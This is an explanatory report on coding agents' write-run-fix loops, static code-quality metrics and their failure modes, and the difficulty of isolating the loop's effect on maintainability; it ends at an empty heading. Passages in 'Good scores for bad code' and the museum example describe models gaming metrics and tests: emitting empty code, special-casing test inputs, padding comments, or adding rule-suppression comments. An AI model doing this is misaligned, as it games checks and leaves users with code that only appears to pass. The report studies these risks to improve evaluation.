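# Passing tests and code quality: what happens to the structure of AI-written code when models write, run and fix it

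## How the write-run-fix loop works, and what tests cannot see

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write computer programs. Early coding assistants suggested a few lines and left the programmer to find out whether they worked. Current tools also run the code, using a write-run-fix loop. The model writes a program, the computer runs it and returns any error messages and test results, and the model corrects the program. This repeats until a stopping rule ends the loop.

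Running the code helps specifically with functional correctness, which means that a program does what its specification asks. Software that people keep using also needs to be maintainable, so that a person or a model can understand the code later and change it without breaking it. Correct code can still be hard to maintain. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, points out that code that passes all its tests may be difficult to read, slow or open to attack.

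### From prompt to revision

A model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a program that sends it instructions, runs the commands it outputs and records the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven such programs, calls this program the harness. The model and harness together make a coding agent.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the parts interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to a programming task, the cycle runs like this:

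1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions, a description of the working folder and a list of tools the model may use.
2. The model answers with a tool call, for example an edit that puts a first draft of the program into a file.
3. The harness carries out the call. Later calls may run the program or its tests.
4. The harness appends the output, error messages included, to the prompt.
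5. The model receives the longer prompt and can revise the draft in the light of what happened.
6. When the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call, the turn is over.

A write-run-fix loop needs very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small teaching agent named Ark, whose main loop takes 18 lines of Python. Ark's model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. Its standing instructions recommend running the tests when a task involves fixing or confirming behaviour, but the main loop doesn't require a test run before the model finishes.

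In Aider, an older open-source agent, the harness does the checking instead of the model. After each edit, the harness looks for errors and failed tests and sends any it finds to the model with a request for a correction. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) calls this a generate-test-repair loop. Nine of the 13 open-source agents in that study leave the choice of each step to the model. In most current agents, then, the model itself decides to carry out the write-run-fix loop, using tools the harness provides.

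### What comes back to the model

Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, sort feedback by source. A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, reports syntax errors and mismatched types. Running the code produces test results and crashes. People contribute review comments, and a model can criticise its own draft or another model's. Kadam adds further sources, such as profilers, which measure where a program spends its time and memory. In the write-run-fix loop, execution feedback means whatever comes back from an attempt to run the code: compiler errors, crash traces, test results and program output.

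Error messages are useful because they are specific. A crash trace shows the line where the program stopped, and a failed test shows the expected value next to the actual one. Neither shows that a function has grown to 300 lines or that a calculation now exists in four slightly different copies.

Some harnesses return a little more. Aider runs flake8, which checks Python code for errors and style violations. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, another open-source agent, attaches the kind of diagnostics a code editor displays to the result of every edit. A model with command-line access can also run any analysis tool, but whether it does depends on the model and its instructions.

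### When the loop stops

In the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, the built-in rule for when to stop is usually looser than requiring the tests to pass.

| Agent | What ends a run by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex CLI | The model ends its turn |
| Gemini CLI | The model ends its turn, or the session reaches 100 turns |
| Pi | The model ends its turn; the designers chose to set no cap |
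| Aider | No correction is pending, or three repair rounds are over |
| Hermes | The model gives a final answer, or 90 iterations are over; the harness refuses the answer if the model changed code without checking it afterwards |

Users can set a stricter rule for when the agent stops. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, *Best practices*, says that "Claude stops when the work looks done", and that without a check to run, looking done is the only signal available. The guide therefore recommends giving the agent a test suite, a build or some other check with a clear pass or fail. The user can ask for the check in the prompt, or set it as a goal that a separate evaluator re-examines after every turn. More strictly, a script can block the end of the turn until the check passes, though Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks.

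A sensible stopping rule also covers failure. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives the example of a loop that writes tests for a folder of code. The loop succeeds when the tests cover the whole folder, but it also stops after two rounds without progress or when it reaches a turn limit.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends deterministic stopping criteria, such as the number of tests passed, so that the model doesn't have to judge what is good enough. This is sound advice for correctness, but anything the criterion leaves out does not affect when the loop stops. For code quality, the article relies on the system around the loop: a clean existing codebase, written standards, and a second agent as reviewer.

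### What the scores measure

ISO/IEC 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), is the international standard for software quality. It defines functional correctness as the "capability of a product to provide accurate results when used by intended users". Nobody can check every use, so developers estimate correctness with tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

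Visible tests are those the model can read or run while it works. Evaluators withhold hidden tests and use them only to score the finished program, because a model can write a program that passes the visible tests without solving the general problem.

The pass rate is usually the share of tasks for which the program passes every test, although some benchmarks count individual tests instead. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independently generated programs passes the hidden tests. If a model generates n programs for a task and c of them pass, the standard estimate is

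pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.3, while pass@5 is about 0.92. An agent may run the visible tests many times before it hands in a program, and the result still counts as a single attempt.

For changes to an existing project, benchmarks report a resolve rate, which is the share of tasks in which the change makes the previously failing tests pass and keeps the project's other tests passing. All these numbers are only as reliable as the tests behind them. When the EvalPlus project made the test suite of HumanEval, a popular benchmark of short functions, 80 times as large, pass@k fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Kadam.

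### What maintainability means

The standard's quality model has nine main characteristics. Functional correctness is only one component of the first, functional suitability, while maintainability is a main characteristic in its own right. arc42, a reference site on software architecture, reproduces the definition: it concerns how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product, whether to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new requirements. A reference page on the standard, *Maintainability*, divides the property into five parts:

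- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others
- reusability: a component can serve in more than one system
- analysability: a maintainer can work out what a change would affect, or where a fault lies
- modifiability: a maintainer can change the code without introducing defects
- testability: a maintainer can set up criteria for the code and check whether it meets them

All five concern what people or tools do to the program later, so maintainability is hard to measure when the code is first written. Researchers often use static analysis instead, which examines source code without running it. Linters such as Pylint look for violations of coding rules, and other tools count code smells. A code smell is a pattern that often points to a design problem even though the program works, such as a very long function or the same block of code pasted into several places.

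Technical debt is the extra future work that a quick solution creates. The usual way to reduce it is refactoring, which means changing code's structure without changing its behaviour. AI-written code can need a lot of refactoring. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost all of Ark under Valente's review, and Valente reports that 55 of the project's 150 commits (saved sets of changes) were refactoring, more than any other category.

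For *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) held industry workshops with several organisations. Participants put maintainability and readability first and warned that generated code may make technical debt build up faster. The researchers also observe that common benchmarks offer little help in judging such qualities.

### Same behaviour, same score

On a test suite with inputs x₁ to xₘ and expected outputs y₁ to yₘ, a program P's score is the share of inputs for which P(xᵢ) = yᵢ. The score depends only on P's outputs, so another program Q that returns the same outputs gets the same score, even if P is a tidy ten-line function and Q is a thousand lines of copied fragments. More tests constrain behaviour more tightly, but two programs with identical behaviour will still get the same score.

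An invented example, offered purely as an illustration, shows how a loop can arrive at the worse of two such programs. A museum charges 5 for children under 12 and 10 for everyone else, with 2 added at the weekend. The model's first draft overlooks the weekend:

```python
def price(age, day):
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Two tests fail. A 30-year-old on Saturday should pay 12, and an 8-year-old on Sunday should pay 7. In the first round of repair the model adds a rule that returns 12 at the weekend. The Saturday test now passes, but the child on Sunday gets a price of 12, so in the second round the model puts another special case on top. (`WEEKEND` stands for the set of Saturday and Sunday.)

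```python
def price(age, day):
    if age < 12 and day in WEEKEND:
        return 7
    if day in WEEKEND:
        return 12
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10
```

All tests pass and the loop stops. A clean rewrite would have followed the museum's own rule:

```python
def price(age, day):
    base = 5 if age < 12 else 10
    extra = 2 if day in WEEKEND else 0
    return base + extra
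```

The two finished versions return the same price for every age and every day, so no test of their output can distinguish them. But their structure differs. The patched version has four decision points, counting each `if` and each `and`, while the rewrite has two. The number 2, the weekend charge, no longer appears in the patched version, so a reader has to infer it from the difference between 5 and 7.

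Suppose the museum introduces a price of 8 for visitors over 65. The rewrite needs one more case in the line that sets `base`. The patched version needs two new branches, one for weekdays and one for weekends, and the weekend branch must come before the line that returns 12 or it will never run. With five age groups and four kinds of day, the patched style requires 5 × 4 = 20 prices, while the style of the rewrite requires 5 + 4 = 9 amounts. Few reviewers would object to either version at its present size, but problems build up when the same kind of repair is repeated a few hundred times.

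A cruder repair would have returned 12 when the age was exactly 30 and the day was Saturday. Hidden tests can catch this, since a 31-year-old would get the wrong price.

Such a rule discourages refactoring. If the model tidies the patched function correctly, the test result doesn't change, but if it makes a mistake, a passing test fails. Measured by tests alone, refactoring can only make the result worse, so a small local patch is safer. Kadam writes that when a tool supplies feedback in a loop, its "verdict becomes the de facto objective", and when the tool is a test suite, that objective doesn't include structure.

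The loop puts no direct pressure on structure, but it doesn't follow that structure gets worse. Models have learned from a lot of human code, some of it good, and may write clean code without being asked. Tests can also determine part of a design, since a test that calls a helper function by name requires that function to exist. Long tasks add indirect pressure, because if tangled code causes the model's own later edits to fail, the tests will catch the failure, though only after the code is tangled.

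So the loop's effect on structure has to be measured. The loop might make structure worse, as each repair adds another branch. It might start with a clean first draft and keep it about as clean. Or the first draft might already be poorly structured, and the loop doesn't improve it because no error message identifies the problem. Comparing the code before and after the loop would reveal a decline, but it would show no change in either of the other two cases. Telling those two apart requires an outside standard, such as code that people wrote for the same purpose, and an agreed way to measure how clean code is.

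## How static code quality is measured, and how the measures fail

Researchers have no agreed measure of how clean code is. They pick from half a dozen static measures, each of which turns source code into a count or a score. These measures capture something other than correctness. Kadam cites a study of C# tasks in which the correlation between correctness and structural quality was only 0.075, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It is much less certain that the measures capture maintainability, particularly for code that language models write.

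### Counting branches

Cyclomatic complexity (CC), which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of linearly independent paths through a function. If a diagram of the function has N blocks of statements and E possible steps from one block to another, then

CC = E − N + 2.

Tools usually calculate the same number by counting decision points and adding one. The patched museum function has a CC of 5, and the clean rewrite has a CC of 3. A higher number means a tester has more cases to cover and a reader has more to keep in mind.

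Cyclomatic complexity (CC) does not depend on names, layout or nesting. A function that turns month numbers into names with twelve `if` tests in a row is easy to read but has a CC of 13. A function with forty lines of dense arithmetic and no branches has a CC of 1.

SonarSource, the company behind the code analyser SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to get closer to a reader's experience. Each break in the linear flow of the code, such as an `if` or a loop, costs one point, plus one more for every level of nesting around it. Leaving aside some finer rules for `else` branches, logical operators and recursion,

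cognitive complexity = Σ (1 + nesting depth).

Three `if` statements in a row have a cognitive complexity of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while three nested inside each other have 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The cyclomatic complexity (CC) is 4 in both cases. Cognitive complexity still depends only on control flow, so a function full of misleading names scores the same as an otherwise identical one with clear names.

### The Maintainability Index

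The Maintainability Index squeezes several measures into one number, with higher values for code that should be easier to maintain. Oman and Hagemeister proposed it in 1992 and, as *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) recounts, calibrated its constants on large Hewlett-Packard projects. The usual form is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln L,

where L is the number of lines and V is the Halstead volume. The volume is N log₂ n for a piece of code with N operators and operands, n of them different.

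With these constants, the index mostly measures length. Raising a function's CC from 5 to 25 lowers the index by 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points. Doubling the function's line count lowers it by 16.2 × ln 2 = 11.2 points, and by another 3.6 if the volume doubles too.

Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, shows the index on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) explains that the original scale ran from 171 down without limit, and that differences among negative scores weren't useful. According to Microsoft's *code metrics values*, any score from 20 to 100 is rated green, meaning good maintainability. This threshold is generous, since a 150-line function with a CC of 20 and a Halstead volume of 6,000 still gets a green rating with a score of about 23.

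The name also covers several different formulas. The documentation of Radon, an open-source tool that computes these metrics for Python, lists three common versions and then uses a fourth, which it derives from two of the others. For a function with 20 lines, a volume of 170, a CC of 5 and no comments, the three common versions give:

| Version | Change from the original | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 94.6 |
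| Software Engineering Institute (SEI) | base-2 logarithms, bonus for comments | 61.3 |
| Visual Studio | rescaled to 0–100 | 55.3 |

The comment term in the SEI's maintainability index is 50 sin(√(2.4C)), where C is the share of comments, and its value depends on whether C is entered as a fraction or a percentage. For code with 9.25% comments, entering 0.0925 adds about 23 points, while entering 9.25 subtracts 50 because the sine is then −1. Published papers don't always make clear which formula they used. *MoTCoder* (2023), which trains models to write modular code, reports a higher index for its method and names Radon as the tool, but the formula it gives uses base-2 logarithms and doesn't rescale the result to 100.

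Comments can affect the maintainability index more than structure does. In *code_transformed* (2025), a study of language models' influence on code, one batch of Python programs from a Qwen model has an average cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 6.27 and 22% comments. Another batch from Qwen has a CC of 2.64 and 6% comments. The more complex batch gets the better index, 77.3 against 66.2. Applying the Visual Studio formula, which ignores comments, to the same averages reverses the order, with roughly 55 against 57.

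### Warnings and copied lines

The simplest way to turn a linter's output into a score is to count the violations per 100 lines. Pylint, which works on Python code, sorts its messages into errors (E), warnings (W), suggestions to refactor (R) and breaches of convention (C). For a program with S statements its default mark out of ten is

10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S.

*PreMaQ* (2026) tries to predict the quality of generated code before a model writes it. It uses a ten-point Code Smell Score built from the same counts.

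Dividing the number of problems by program size doesn't remove the effect of size. Pylint flags any file or function that lacks a docstring, a short description at the top. An otherwise clean four-statement program missing both a file docstring and a function docstring scores 10 − 10 × 2/4 = 5, while a 40-statement program with the same two omissions scores 9.5.

The same effect probably explains a pattern in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), which profiled the code of several models. For OpenAI's o3, Pylint issues fell from 52 per 100 lines on easy tasks to 27 on hard ones. Nearly all of the drop was in convention messages, which fell from 47 to 22, and the programs for hard tasks had fewer than half as many functions per 100 lines. SonarQube's count of maintainability issues in the same programs rose slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9, so the drop in Pylint issues alone doesn't show that o3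 writes cleaner code for harder problems.

Pylint and the Maintainability Index can also rank the same solutions differently. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for maintaining existing projects, found that models' successful solutions scored better than the human reference solutions on Pylint but worse on the index. It concludes that model code is clean on the surface and complex underneath. The index can't establish this, though it may be right, because length and (in some versions) comments affect the index more than complexity does.

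SonarQube and PMD, an analyser best known for checking Java, each have their own rules, so counts from different tools are not comparable. Kadam reports that, of two security scanners run on the same generated code, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%.

Duplication has the simplest formula, copied lines divided by total lines. A high share is a warning because a maintainer who fixes a fault in one copy has to find the others. The result depends on how long a passage must be to count as a copy and how much two copies may differ. A strict detector can miss four slightly different versions of a calculation, which are riskier to maintain than four identical ones.

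### Ratings by a language model

Static rules can't judge whether a name is misleading or a comment is useful, so many researchers give the code to a language model with a list of criteria and ask for a score. The score depends on the criteria, the wording of the prompt and the model used as the judge.

So far, language models' readability ratings agree poorly with people's. Kadam reports that on the CoReEval benchmark, model scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older statistical model of readability, which doesn't use a language model, correlated at 0.31 on the Java code.

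Judges also react to things that should not matter. Kadam's review cites work in which general-purpose judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers in their own style. Judges also prefer longer explanations of code, while developers prefer shorter ones. In another experiment, judges scored whether code was correct, and every judge changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renamed variables or added comments, that did not change the code's behaviour. Renaming a variable may affect readability, but it should not affect a correctness score.

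Correcting for length helps with one of these biases. Kadam used a separate, length-controlled judge to rescore a third of the submissions to FrontierCode, a benchmark in which a model grades code against a published rubric. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This suggests that the grading is consistent, but two models can give similar scores that a developer would disagree with.

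### SlopCodeBench's two measures

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes as an agent keeps extending it. The researchers decided against the Maintainability Index because a single composite score can hide what went wrong. Code can grow wordier without any function becoming more complex, and complexity can build up in one function while the codebase hardly grows. They measure the first problem as verbosity and the second as structural erosion.

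For erosion, each function f first gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(source lines of f).

The square root keeps length from dominating. Erosion is then the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10, a cutoff taken from Radon:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions).

For example, a program might have one large function and three small ones. The large function has a CC of 12 and 64 lines, so its mass is 12 × 8 = 96. Each small function has a CC of 4 and 16 lines, so its mass is 4 × 4 = 16. The total is 96 + 48 = 144, and erosion is 96/144 = 0.67.

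Splitting the large function in half might turn its 11 decision points into one function with a CC of 7 and another with a CC of 6, each 32 lines long. No function would then exceed the cutoff, so erosion would drop to 0. This would happen whether the halves were two sensible steps with clear names or somebody had simply cut the function at line 32 and passed nine variables from one half to the other.

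Because of the cutoff, raising the CC of every function from 10 to 11 raises the codebase's score from 0 to 1. Adding code can also lower the score. In the example, adding nine small functions, each with a mass of 16, would bring the total to 288 and halve erosion to 0.33 without changing the large function.

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether the exact definition of erosion mattered by trying cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12 with three ways of counting size. In all nine versions, higher erosion went with a slightly higher cost of the agent's next step. The cutoff may therefore do little harm in averages over many runs, as long as the agents never see the score, as in *SlopCodeBench*. That condition would not hold if a team put erosion into a write-run-fix loop, because the agents would then be responding to the score.

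Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ cloned lines| / |all lines|.

The union sign means that a line in both groups counts once. The flagged lines come from 137 patterns for ast-grep, a tool that searches code by its structure. The researchers drew the patterns from verbose code they had seen, best practices and complaints on social media. Typical targets are a loop that tracks list positions where Python offers something simpler, or a hand-written search for the smaller of two values. Some patterns are matters of taste, such as one that flags naming an intermediate result and using it once, which adds a line but may also explain the calculation.

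The clone half of the verbosity measure can penalize deliberate duplication. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.451, against an average of 0.19 for the 473 human-maintained repositories in the study. Orlanski and colleagues attribute this to the library's practice of keeping separate files for each model architecture. The copies make it harder to change something common to all of them, but each file can be read on its own.

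The definition of verbosity has also changed. In the first release, *slop code bench*, the measure included a language-model judge with 45 criteria, such as "narration comments" and features nobody had requested. The paper uses only patterns and clones. *scb-check*, the benchmark's command-line tool, adds structural rules, which flag, for instance, functions that only call another function. The patterns and structural rules work only on Python. For Rust or JavaScript, the tool counts only cloned lines, so an equally wordy program would score lower than in Python.

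### One run, two scores

The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, shows what such revisions can do to a result. It lists a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness. Here are the quality figures for that run on an earlier version of the page and in November 2026:

| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Earlier version | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.269 | 0.319 |
| Flagged lines | 0.249 | 0.890 |
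| Cloned lines | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Erosion | 0.494 | 0.494 |

The verbosity score rose by nearly a fifth between the two versions, while the harness version, the cost of $1.51 per checkpoint and the erosion score stayed the same. The rise almost certainly came from a change in the scoring, not in the code.

The flagged share is odder because in November it is larger than verbosity, which is supposed to include it. Snorkel AI still defines the flagged share as the percentage of lines that the rules flag, and verbosity as the union, so verbosity should be at least as large as each of its parts and no larger than their sum. In the earlier version, verbosity is 0.269, which is within the expected range of 0.249 to 0.296 (0.249 + 0.047). In November, it should be at least 0.890, but it is 0.319. At least one of the definitions must be wrong for the November numbers. A typing error in one row can't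 explain this, because the flagged share is larger in all 34 rows.

One possible explanation is that the column now gives flagged lines as a share of verbose lines instead of all lines. For GPT-5.5, that would be 0.890 × 0.319 = 0.284 of all lines, and adding the clones gives up to 0.328, enough to account for its verbosity of 0.319. For GPT-6 Astra at the highest effort setting, the same calculation gives at most 0.150, slightly below the listed 0.158. The structural rules in *scb-check* could account for the difference. This explanation is a guess that fits the arithmetic, and the column is best not used until its definition is corrected.

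The rescoring also changed the order of models. One run of MiniMax M2.7 had a verbosity of 0.265 on the earlier leaderboard, just below GPT-5.5, but 0.378 in November, well above it. Erosion scores also changed for some runs, although the stated formula had not. GLM 5.1 in the OpenCode harness went from 0.550 to 0.698 with the same strict solve rate and cost. A difference of 0.05 between two models on this leaderboard is therefore no larger than the difference between two versions of the scoring, so comparisons make sense only within one version.

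### Good scores for bad code

Most of these measures improve as code is removed, because an empty program has no branches, warnings or copied lines. The Visual Studio maintainability index rises towards its maximum as a file shrinks, and the program `x = 1` scores about 95. The formula is undefined for an empty file because zero has no logarithm. In Kadam's review, deleted code received a perfect maintainability score.

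Models can learn this shortcut in training. Kadam describes REAL, a method that rewards a model for secure and maintainable code. When its developers rewarded quality alone, the model produced empty code or comments, which scored highest. Adding a reward for passing tests prevents this, but a program with a special case for every test can still pass them all and be very hard to maintain.

An agent can also improve its score in subtler ways that leave the program working. It can bring a function's complexity just below the threshold, pad a file with comments, or add docstrings that repeat the function's name. In *scb-check*, a comment in the source can suppress a rule finding on a particular line. This has a legitimate use, since code that handles untidy outside data often needs checks that would be wasteful elsewhere, but an agent told to clear all findings could add these comments instead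 of improving the code. Clone and erosion findings can't be suppressed this way. Kadam also mentions repairs that passed CodeQL's checks but that human reviewers rejected.

Kadam recommends judging each kind of quality with at least one measure that the method under test did not optimise, for the same reason that evaluators keep some tests hidden. Kadam also recommends reporting scores both for all programs and for the correct ones alone, and having people review a sample to check whether the automatic measures reflect code quality.

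### Predicting maintenance effort

In industry workshops that Sun and colleagues held, one participant was dissatisfied with existing maintainability metrics and questioned whether they reflect the effort that maintenance takes in practice.

Cognitive complexity is the best-supported measure. A meta-analysis that Kadam cites combined about 24,000 human ratings of 427 code snippets. People took longer to understand snippets with higher cognitive complexity and rated them as harder. The link between cognitive complexity and correct understanding was less clear. Reading a snippet is also only part of maintenance, because the person still has to find the right place in a large system, make the change and avoid breaking something else.

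Support for these measures is weaker for AI-written code. Kadam reports that readability models trained on human-written code had only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-generated Java. Across 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity metrics provided little information once the analysis controlled for size. In experiments with MaintainCoder, a system for generating maintainable code, the Maintainability Index and CC indicated opposite changes in quality, so at least one was misleading.

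Size is hard to beat as a predictor. Orlanski and colleagues measured how strongly various metrics at one checkpoint correlate with the agent's cost at the next:

| Metric | Correlation with next-step cost |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.502 |
| Highest CC of any function | 0.356 |
| Average CC | 0.218 |
| Erosion | 0.167 |
| Flagged patterns per line | 0.151 |
| Share of cloned lines | 0.114 |

Erosion had almost no relation to whether the next checkpoint passed its tests. The costs are dollars spent running an agent, which are at best a rough proxy for human effort. An agent costs more to run when it reads more text, so a bigger codebase costs more to extend even if it is well built. This probably explains some of the lead that lines of code have over the other measures in the table.

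## Why the effect of the loop on quality is hard to isolate

Even a perfect measure of maintainability would not isolate the effect of the write-run-fix loop on code. Comparing programs that a model wrote with and without the loop is not enough, because the two sets often cover different tasks, meet different requirements or take different amounts of compute to generate, and any of these differences can change a quality score.

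### Rescued tasks change the average

Several benchmarks score quality only for programs that pass their tests. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks at its first attempt, and those programs have a mean cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 4. The loop then rescues 20 harder tasks, whose solutions need more branches and have a mean CC of 10. The new mean is

(60 × 4 + 20 × 10) / 80 = 5.5.

Average complexity has gone up by more than a third, although no program got worse. The increase is a composition effect: the average now includes different programs.

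The same effect can hide damage. If the loop adds 1 to the CC of each of the first 60 programs and fixes 20 trivial ones with a CC of 1, the mean is (60 × 5 + 20 × 1) / 80 = 4, the same as before.

Comparing each task's code before and after the loop avoids this problem. In the first example, the 60 programs that already passed did not change. The 20 tasks that passed only after the loop are harder to compare, because the earlier code is a failing draft that may be short only because it is incomplete. A fairer comparison for them is a correct solution from another source, such as a person.

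Scoring every program, passing or failing, avoids selection bias but favors unfinished programs. Kadam recommends reporting both figures but gives maintainability scores only for all outputs, and acknowledges that a technique that lowers correctness could appear to produce more maintainable code because some of its failing programs are short.

### New requirements add complexity

On longer tasks the requirements grow, so a before-and-after comparison no longer holds the task constant. In the museum function, for example, adding a price for visitors over 65 raises the CC of the clean version from 3 to 4 and the CC of the patched version from 5 to 8. Without the clean version for reference, all three points added to the patched version would look like decay, although one of them comes from the new price.

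Orlanski and colleagues compare their agents with the histories of 473 human-maintained repositories. Structural erosion rises in 77% of the agents' runs but also in 53% of the repositories, so zero decay is clearly the wrong baseline for judging the agents.

The human baseline is imperfect, though. The researchers sampled up to 30 commits per repository, and a commit can be a one-line fix, while the agent has to add new features at every checkpoint. Some repositories also have up to two million lines of code, so one bad function hardly changes their overall score.

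A closer baseline would be people extending the same programs through the same checkpoints. It would be cheaper to run the same agent again with the complete final specification from the start. Both finished programs would have to meet the same requirements, so a consistent difference in erosion would come from building in stages.

### Feedback usually comes with extra compute

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) compares a single attempt with several rounds of correction on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In each new round, the model receives the website's verdict, advice on how to respond to it and all its earlier solutions, and it also gets another attempt at the problem. Any of these could be the reason if the final program is better or messier.

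*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on translating whole codebases, has a similar difficulty. In one experiment, Claude Code worked on each of ten projects in five successive sessions. The share of hidden tests passed rose by an average of 11.0 percentage points between the first session and the fifth, but by then the agent had also used about five times as much compute.

Extra attempts can help substantially even without feedback between them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five independent attempts, though a team would still need a way to recognise the successful attempt.

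An experiment with four arms can separate these influences. With a budget of four model calls, it could look like this:

| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| One shot | The model writes one program and stops |
| Revision without running | The model rereads and revises its draft three times |
| Revision with running | The harness also runs each draft and returns the results before the next revision |
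| Repeated sampling | The model writes four independent programs and the harness picks one |

The last three arms use the same number of calls. The first three should start from the same draft so that the same-task comparison is exact.

The difference between revising with and without running the code is the effect of execution feedback. Comparing one-shot generation with revision without running the code shows the effect of rewriting, including the extra calls it takes. Repeated sampling uses the same number of calls but no rewriting, so if its programs are as correct as the loop's but less tangled, the loop's extra tangle comes from repeated revision, not from the extra calls.

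Repeated sampling needs a rule for picking one program from the samples. Visible tests are a reasonable choice because the loop uses them too, although in repeated sampling the results are not fed back to the model. If the rule also counts linter warnings, as in Kadam's re-evaluation of quality techniques, the comparison needs a different measure of quality.

Allowing each method the same number of model calls doesn't fully equalize compute. In the same re-evaluation, the iterative methods often stopped early and used only about 60% of their allowed calls on average. Some calls are also much longer than others, and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) that Claude Opus 5.5 uses for reasoning isn't disclosed.

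Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, come closest to isolating execution. They gave three agents the same 200 SWE-bench tasks under several rules about running code, from a ban to unlimited use. With the ban, the agents could still read the repository and revise their edits. Here is how the two extremes compare across the 600 combinations of agent and task:

| Outcome | Combinations |
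|---|---|
| Solved in both arms | 269 |
| Solved only with execution | 29 |
| Solved only without execution | 24 |
| Solved in neither arm | 278 |

Even in this experiment, the conditions differed in more than whether the agent could run code. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it couldn't, so its comparison reflects differences in both feedback and compute. Codex used between 1% and 14% fewer, so its compute was much closer to equal across conditions. Despite the ban, Claude Code at first still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and roughly half of those attempts returned a usable result. Lin and colleagues repeated half of Claude Code's tasks with the test commands blocked, and it solved 63% of them, compared with 67% when it could run code freely.

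The two-arm comparison didn't measure code quality, but the 269 combinations of task and agent solved in both arms would be a good place to measure it. Each pair of patches comes from the same agent on the same task, and both pass, so a different mix of tasks or agents can't explain a difference in structure. The two arms produced identical patches in only 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex.

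### Tests make mistakes in both directions

All these comparisons rely on tests to decide which programs are correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks that o3 solved reliably.

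In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One task is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a valid solution that uses a different name fails before any of its behaviour is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality outside the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

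Over-strict tests also distort quality averages. If a study scores only passing programs, its average leaves out a well-structured solution to the type-hint task that failed the tests just because of a name.

Weak tests cause the opposite error by letting incomplete or special-cased code into the average. An audit of failed tasks is unlikely to find weak tests, because the code they wrongly accept is counted as a success. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, looked for both kinds of error. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted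 review. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

Many of these faults arise because the benchmarks reuse tests that developers wrote to check one change. Tests written for the benchmark itself can be much more reliable. Kadam reports that an independent judge disputed the verdict in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro but only 1.4% on DeepSWE, whose developers wrote the checks by hand.

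Wrong tests inside the loop can cause a model to change working code. *ExeCRE* (2026), which presents a method for filtering out unreliable model-generated tests, describes a LeetCode problem where the first solution passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed a test generated from a faulty reference program. That failure would normally trigger a needless correction, which could add a branch to the code.

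The loop ends too early when the model's own tests pass on incorrect code. Lin and colleagues examined tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. When the agent had tested its patch, at least one of its own test runs had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. A study of the loop should therefore record both the results of the model's own tests and whether the code was correct, and have people check a sample of passes as well as failures.

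### Passing most tests is not solving most tasks

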